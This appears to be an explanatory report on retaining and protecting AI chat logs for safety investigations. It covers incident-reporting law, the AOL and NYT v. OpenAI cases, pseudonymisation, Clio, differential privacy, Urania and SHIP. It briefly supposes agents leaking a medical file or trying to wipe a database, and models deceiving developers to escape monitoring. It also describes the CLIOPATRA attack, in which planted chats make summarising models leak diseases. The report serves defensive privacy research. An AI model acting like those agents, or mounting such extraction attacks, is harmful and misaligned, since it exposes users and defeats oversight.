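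Investigators have good reasons to want more than the legal minimum. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to keep chat logs for at least six months.

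Many incidents come to light only because a person complains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Suppose an agent sends a customer's medical file to a stranger in March, the developer deletes the text of the interaction in April, and the customer discovers the error in June. The developer may then be unable to find out why it happened.

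The European definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. If an agent tries to wipe a hospital's database and a permission check stops it, there may be nothing to report, even though the log would help prevent the next attempt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's law is broader in one respect. It can require a report when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Incidents, like sessions, are also hard to count. Regulators have no settled rule for whether one faulty model that misleads 500 people has caused one incident or 500.

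Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers include redacted logs in their incident reports and make more complete logs available to investigators on request. This limits who can read the more complete logs, but developers still need to have kept them.

Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to be traceable and private, and admit that the two aims conflict. They propose that monitoring user data should require either informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, in which they include pseudonymisation. This does not fit the GDPR very well, because consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data, and a developer that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data.

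### AOL's search logs

Stating a purpose for a log does not control how others use it after publication. In August 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches that roughly 650,000 people had made over three months, intending them for academic research. AOL had replaced usernames with numbers, but each person kept the same number throughout, so anyone could read one person's searches in order.

Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. None of these searches revealed much on its own, but AOL had linked them under one user number, so the reporters only had to find a person who matched them.

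Her log was also easy to misread. She had looked up a range of medical complaints, and she told the reporters that she often did so on behalf of friends. A reader who assumed that every search under her number was about her would have wrongly concluded that she had several illnesses.

AOL took the files down within days and apologised, but other people had already copied them. Researchers still use them, and Halfaker and colleagues derived a useful two-hour session threshold from them. Arnold's searches have therefore contributed to research that she had no opportunity to refuse, long after AOL tried to withdraw them.

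### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can change what happens to a log even if no one publishes it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The publishers in the case wanted chat logs as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

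Because of the order, OpenAI no longer erased ordinary ChatGPT users' deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the objection failed. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep some of the data it had already preserved.

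The second dispute, which people often confuse with the first, was about handing logs over. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to search that sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so most of it probably came from chats that users had left in their accounts.

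OpenAI objected in part that each log was a complete conversation, which reveals far more about someone than a single prompt and answer. That is true, and it also makes whole conversations better evidence, because someone who asks for the rest of an article in five separate messages might not appear to be copying it in any one of them. The court relied on the de-identification and on an order restricting who could see the logs. These are real protections, and the disclosure was far narrower than AOL's. But the publishers' lawyers could now use conversations that people had started to get help with an essay or a divorce.

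European law would not have prevented every such use either, since the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. Even a developer that keeps its promise not to reuse a log for advertising cannot promise that no court will ever ask for the log.

### The case for broad safety logging, and against it

The best argument for broad logging is still that nobody can record an event after it turns out to matter. Complete logs can also help clear people of false accusations. If a company accuses a customer's agent of deleting the company's files, the complete log may show that another program deleted them, while a log of only flagged events would make the customer look guilty.

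Critics can answer that any message might turn out to matter, so the same reasoning supports keeping every message forever. Broad logs also lead to uses and accidents unrelated to safety. At Meta, for example, staff throughout the company could open the data from its keystroke programme. Sidhu and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data, so removing names reduces the harm of a leak but does not eliminate it.

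The disagreement is easier to settle if the question of how much to record is separated from how long to keep it. If traffic is steady, a developer that keeps all chats for a year has about 12 times as many for a thief to steal or a court to demand as one that keeps them for a month. Keeping the older 11 months is justified only if investigations regularly need them, which a developer could check by noting the age of each record its investigators use. Until it has those figures, keeping broad logs for a few weeks, and longer for specific incidents and unusually risky agents, is much easier to defend as necessary than keeping everyone's chats for a year.

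### Whether people ask different questions when recorded

People can also change their behavior when they think they are being recorded. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Visits fell by roughly a fifth, and comparison groups of articles did not show the same drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found that, after the revelations, people in several countries made fewer Google searches that others had rated as likely to get the searcher into trouble with the US government.

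Both studies used total traffic, so they cannot show why any individual stopped looking. They also concern government surveillance just as it became front-page news, which is a far bigger shock than a paragraph in a chatbot's privacy policy. They are decent evidence that surveillance can deter lawful reading, but only weakly indicate how much a 30-day log would deter it.

Whether people expect a human to read what they write may matter more. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people take a health interview with an animated character on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running the character reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was controlling it. If chatbot users feel the same way, automated monitoring may inhibit them less than human review, though this might change if they read about a court order that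 could let people see their chats.

Evidence from chatbots on whether logging deters users is mixed at best. Some WildChat users typed in sensitive details even though they had agreed to share their chats, but anyone who objected would have left before contributing one, so the dataset cannot show how many people the notice put off. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million in July 2025 to 800 million that autumn, a period that included most of the summer when OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats. People evidently did not leave in large numbers, though they may have become more careful about what they asked.

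Even a modest change of that kind would distort a safety statistic. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a fifth of those people kept using ChatGPT but stopped mentioning suicide for fear that somebody would read their chats, the measured rate would fall to 0.12%. OpenAI's figures would look better because they missed about 240,000 people a week, out of 800 million users.

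## Protecting people in logs that can still be regrouped

Developers can make logs safer to keep by removing details, restricting access or storing only summaries. Some of these measures still let analysts redefine sessions and users later, while others permanently prevent it.

### Personal details and account codes

Software can remove names, phone numbers and email addresses before it stores a chat. The times and account codes stay the same, so an analyst can still change the inactivity threshold, and there is usually enough text left to split chats by topic. But some evidence for linking accounts is lost. For example, if two accounts mention the same unusual surname, a log that replaces every name with "[name]" no longer shows the match. Replacing that surname with the same code everywhere would preserve the match but also help anyone trying to identify the person.

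Models that remove personal details also miss some. *CLIOPATRA* tested a local copy of Clio's first step on 100 invented medical chats. A small Claude model, instructed to leave out identifying information, still included the patient's age in 22 summaries and the disease in 49. The instructions mention names and addresses, not ages or diseases, and a summary of a medical question is of little use without the disease. But an age, a gender and a few symptoms may together identify somebody.

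Replacing account numbers or network addresses with codes protects people only if outsiders cannot recalculate the codes. A plain hash, which uses no secret key, is weak protection because anyone can hash every possible input and look for a match. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer that hashes a million per second would get through all of them in about 72 minutes. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

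The developer also has to decide how often to change the key. A daily change stops analysts from counting returning users and splits sessions at midnight, so someone who chats from 23:50 to 00:20 becomes two users with one session each. With a monthly change, analysts can follow users within a month, but a person active in January, February and March counts as three users for the quarter.

A developer could also keep the old keys in a separate system and release them only for an approved investigation. Analysts would see monthly codes in their everyday work, but investigators could still connect an attacker's activity over a year. But a thief or a court might also obtain the keys.

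### Separate storage and controlled queries

The developer can also store the text in one database and the times and account codes in another, connected by a random event number. Analysts can then calculate sessions without access to the messages. The developer can delete the text after 30 days and keep the rest for longer. If a classifier labels each message before it is deleted, analysts can later regroup the labels by session or user, but they cannot apply a new definition of misuse.

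Both databases remain sensitive. Thelma Arnold was identified from her searches even though her name was not attached to them, and Elsaghbini and colleagues recognised people from the times and domains of their website visits.

Access controls leave the whole log intact, so people with permission can still regroup it in any way. In a strict version, analysts never see individual events. They submit queries and receive counts only for groups above a minimum size, and the system records each query.

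Two counts that look harmless separately can together reveal something about specific people. Suppose an analyst finds that 25 accounts at a company asked about depression. The analyst then decides that shared accounts distort the figures, removes the only shared account, and gets 24. Anyone who sees both counts and knows that Anna and Ben share that account can work out that at least one of them asked about depression. Both counts are above a minimum of 20, and a reviewer who checks each query separately would probably approve both.

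If the developer deletes the log after calculating its totals, nobody can run the second query. But analysts also can't correct a bad definition of a session or user, because they can merge totals but not split them.

| Protection | Remaining risk | Regrouping still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details | Missed details, or ordinary details that identify someone in combination | By time and account, and usually by topic |
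| Codes with one stable key | Anyone with the log can follow an account throughout it | By time and user |
| Codes with a monthly key, old keys destroyed | A detailed record of each account within a month | By time and user, within each month |
| Separate storage of text and metadata | Someone with access to both can join them | By time and user without the text; by topic with it |
| Access controls and audited queries | Misuse by authorised staff, or comparison of several results | Every kind the log allows |
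| Model-written summaries with minimum group sizes | Private details in a summary | Merging groups, unless the original log still exists |
| Deletion after aggregation | Whatever the totals reveal | Merging totals |

### Clio's privacy layers

Clio combines several of these protections. It instructs the models that write the summaries and descriptions to leave out private information, and it drops small clusters and any whose descriptions still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

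Tamkin and colleagues tested these four layers by running Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They rated the privacy of its output at each stage from 1 to 5, and counted output rated 1 or 2 as containing private information. Very little private information remained in the cluster descriptions, and they found none in the final clusters.

This is good evidence that Clio seldom exposes people by accident, but 5,000 conversations do not produce many clusters. If clusters averaged 50 conversations, there would be 100, and finding no leaks in 100 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. The test also used ordinary conversations, whose authors were not trying to defeat the protections.

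Analysts who still have the conversations can run Clio again with a different question or unit of analysis. Someone with only the published clusters can merge similar ones, but cannot tell how many of the conversations came from the same person.

### Recovering private details from summaries

*CLIOPATRA* tests what a deliberate attacker could learn about someone from Clio's cluster descriptions. The attacker already knows a few facts about the person and adds chats to the data designed to make Clio's models reveal more. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out the disease.

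The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy. In the worst case for privacy, the attacker extracted a disease from 65 of 100 target chats and was almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker gave an answer for only 17 of the 100, but all 17 were correct. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for about a quarter of those patients.

Larger datasets made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the number of diseases extracted with Claude models fell from 26 in a dataset of 1,000 chats to 2 in a dataset of 100,000. Random sampling would also hinder the attacker. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 400, the target's chat would usually be absent, and the attacker would have to add about 400 times as many chats to get enough of them into the sample.

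In a test, the model that checks cluster descriptions flagged none of 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It gave the best possible privacy rating to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and that ages and symptoms are common. Minimum group sizes also gave weak protection, because the attacker's own chats counted towards the minimum. A rule that requires 20 accounts protects somebody only if the other 19 belong to different people, and checking this means linking accounts to people.

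Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In a later outside audit, testers could not re-identify any users. The researchers object that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, could plant chats before a study. The objection is reasonable now that Anthropic gives outside groups access to results, but nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the researchers who raised the objection, also helped develop Urania, a system with stronger formal protection.

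### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. The developer adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if that record were missing. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

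A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the main limit, and can be zero.

Suppose 40 conversations in a log are about a particular illness, and one of them is Anna's. Without hers, there would be 39. The developer adds a random whole number z to the count, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). With ε = 0.5, these are the chances of publishing four possible counts:

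| Published count | With Anna's conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| 39 | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| 40 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| 41 | 14.9% | 9.0% |

In each row, one chance is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the other. If somebody thought there was a 50% chance that Anna's conversation was in the log, a published count of 40 would raise this to 62%, and no other count could raise it further. This limit holds whatever else the person knows, even if they know every other conversation.

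The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it hardly affects a count of 4,000 but makes a count of three nearly meaningless. Differential privacy is a poor way to find a single dangerous user, because a result that reliably changed because of one person's conversation would break the guarantee.

### Urania's summaries of AI use

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply differential privacy to Clio because its output is descriptive text, not numbers. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by having the model write each description from a short list of keywords.

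Like Clio, Urania turns a summary of each conversation into an embedding. It then runs a differentially private version of k-means that outputs only the cluster centres. After assigning each conversation to the nearest centre, it adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that seem too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model sees only those keywords when it writes the cluster's description, so it can't leak conversations, even if somebody has planted instructions in them.

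Each step that uses the conversations has its own ε, and the total is the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal protection. The totals here include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list:

| Total ε | Topic overlap with the Clio-style summaries |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.907 |
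| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.078 |

Between the second and last rows, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering step, which found fewer centres as the budget shrank and put some of them where there were no conversations.

Urania's descriptions were also vaguer. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style description was about Russian language support, while Urania's was about "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared pairs of descriptions preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice what Urania's descriptions leave out.

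The privacy guarantee was weak at the settings that preserved most topics. One conversation could in theory make a result 24 million times as likely with ε = 17, and 148 times as likely with ε = 5. These are worst cases, and actual attacks may achieve much less. In a small test, Liu and colleagues used a detector to infer from the summaries whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the Clio-style system, where guessing would score 0.5. With 200 runs per system, that difference could easily be due to chance.

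The attack in *CLIOPATRA* gives clearer evidence. The attacker's answers were correct 48% of the time against Urania with ε = 25 and Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. Because of the noise, Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. With ε = 50, the figure rose to 65%, and with one other family of models it reached 100%.

A larger dataset can be analyzed with a much smaller privacy budget, because the same amount of noise matters less. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They kept the total ε to 0.04 or less and still got about 800 clusters, including one about pictures of people in Brazil football shirts. But the noise was too large to compare precisely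 how people worded their prompts, and they dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

A differential privacy guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as one record. In Google's study, Tucker-Ray and colleagues counted each conversation as one record, which protects someone who used Gemini once much better than someone who used it every day.

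Suppose ten of the 40 conversations about the illness in the earlier example were Anna's. Removing all ten would change the count from 40 to 30, and noise of about three would not hide the difference. In general, if a method protects one conversation with a budget of ε (and δ = 0), a person with k conversations has only the weaker guarantee of kε.

For someone with 200 conversations in Google's data, the privacy limit of 0.04 per conversation adds up to 200 × 0.04 = 8. An outsider who thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that one particular conversation was in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 1.04 in 1,000. For all 200 conversations together, the odds could rise by a factor of up to e^8, or about 2,981, which would take the same 1 in 1,000 chance to about 75%. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the published guarantee does not rule out a leak this large.

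To protect people instead of conversations, the developer has to add more noise. Hiding up to 200 conversations from one person with ε = 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 566 for each count. A common compromise is to limit how many conversations each person can contribute. A limit of five lowers the standard deviation to about 14. However, someone with 200 conversations would then have no more influence than someone with five, so the data would be less useful for measuring the share of all conversations that involve misuse.

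A limit per person works only if the developer has already linked each person's conversations. Somebody with 20 unlinked accounts would have 20 separate limits, so their guarantee would weaken from 0.5 to 10. Treating two people as one is safer for privacy, because if Anna and Ben share an account, they share one limit and each has at least the promised protection.

The right unit to protect may also be larger than a person. Clio is meant to avoid revealing information about a 15-person business, but a guarantee of 0.5 for each employee gives the business as a whole a weaker guarantee of 7.5. Similarly, if an agent runs every night and the guarantee covers each run separately, the person who scheduled it gets a guarantee 30 times weaker over a month.

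The developer must choose this unit before publishing, because the amount of noise depends on it. If the developer later decides it should have protected people, it can calculate how weak the old guarantee was for them, but it cannot add noise to copies others have already downloaded. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem for Urania.

### The privacy cost of new definitions

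Repeated queries use up the budget because the values of ε add up. Suppose the analyst who had 36 ways to measure a change in misuse publishes all 36 results with ε = 0.5 each. The total is 18, which is a very weak guarantee. Keeping the total at 0.5 would leave about 0.014 for each result, and the standard deviation of the noise in a simple count would rise from about 2.8 to about 100. More careful accounting can reduce the total, but each new query still adds to it.

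An analyst cannot avoid this by trying all 36 definitions on the original log and adding noise only to the most striking result, because the choice of result also depends on people's data, and the privacy guarantee for the published number does not cover that choice. Fixing the definitions in advance therefore saves privacy budget and prevents false findings.

Some groupings use less of the privacy budget. If each conversation has one language, the developer can publish a count for each of 30 languages and use ε only once, because removing a conversation changes only one count. The same is true of monthly counts if the protected unit is a conversation. If the unit is a person, the privacy losses can add up, because the same person may appear every month.

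Analysts can do further calculations on a published result without reducing anyone's privacy further. A developer could therefore publish noisy hourly counts once and let analysts combine them into days or weeks. Each hourly count has its own noise, so the noise in a daily total would have a standard deviation of about 14, compared with 2.8 if the developer had published the daily count directly. Analysts also couldn't use the hourly counts to test a new inactivity threshold, because they wouldn't know which events came from the same user.

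*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make a single release useful for many later questions. Analysts first list what they want to know, and a model turns the list into attributes such as topic and kind of task. The system classifies each conversation by these attributes, then publishes a table of invented conversations with similar overall statistics. Analysts can filter and regroup the rows as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

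To compare systems, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent answer questions about WildChat using only what each system had published. It answered 53% to 63% correctly with SHIP, and 6% or 7% with Urania. They acknowledge that this gap is unsurprising, because they designed SHIP for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP's best score came with the strictest privacy budget (ε = 1), which adds the most noise. More noise should not improve the answers, so differences of a few percentage points between SHIP's scores probably mean little.

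SHIP did badly on questions about the order of events. Chen and colleagues created conversations that moved through several topics and asked for the most common complete sequences. Even with ε = 10, the published table contained too many short sequences and did not reproduce the longer ones. SHIP treats each complete sequence as a separate category, so a long sequence can be too rare to distinguish from the noise even if every topic in it is common. An analyst would still need the original messages to divide those conversations by topic.
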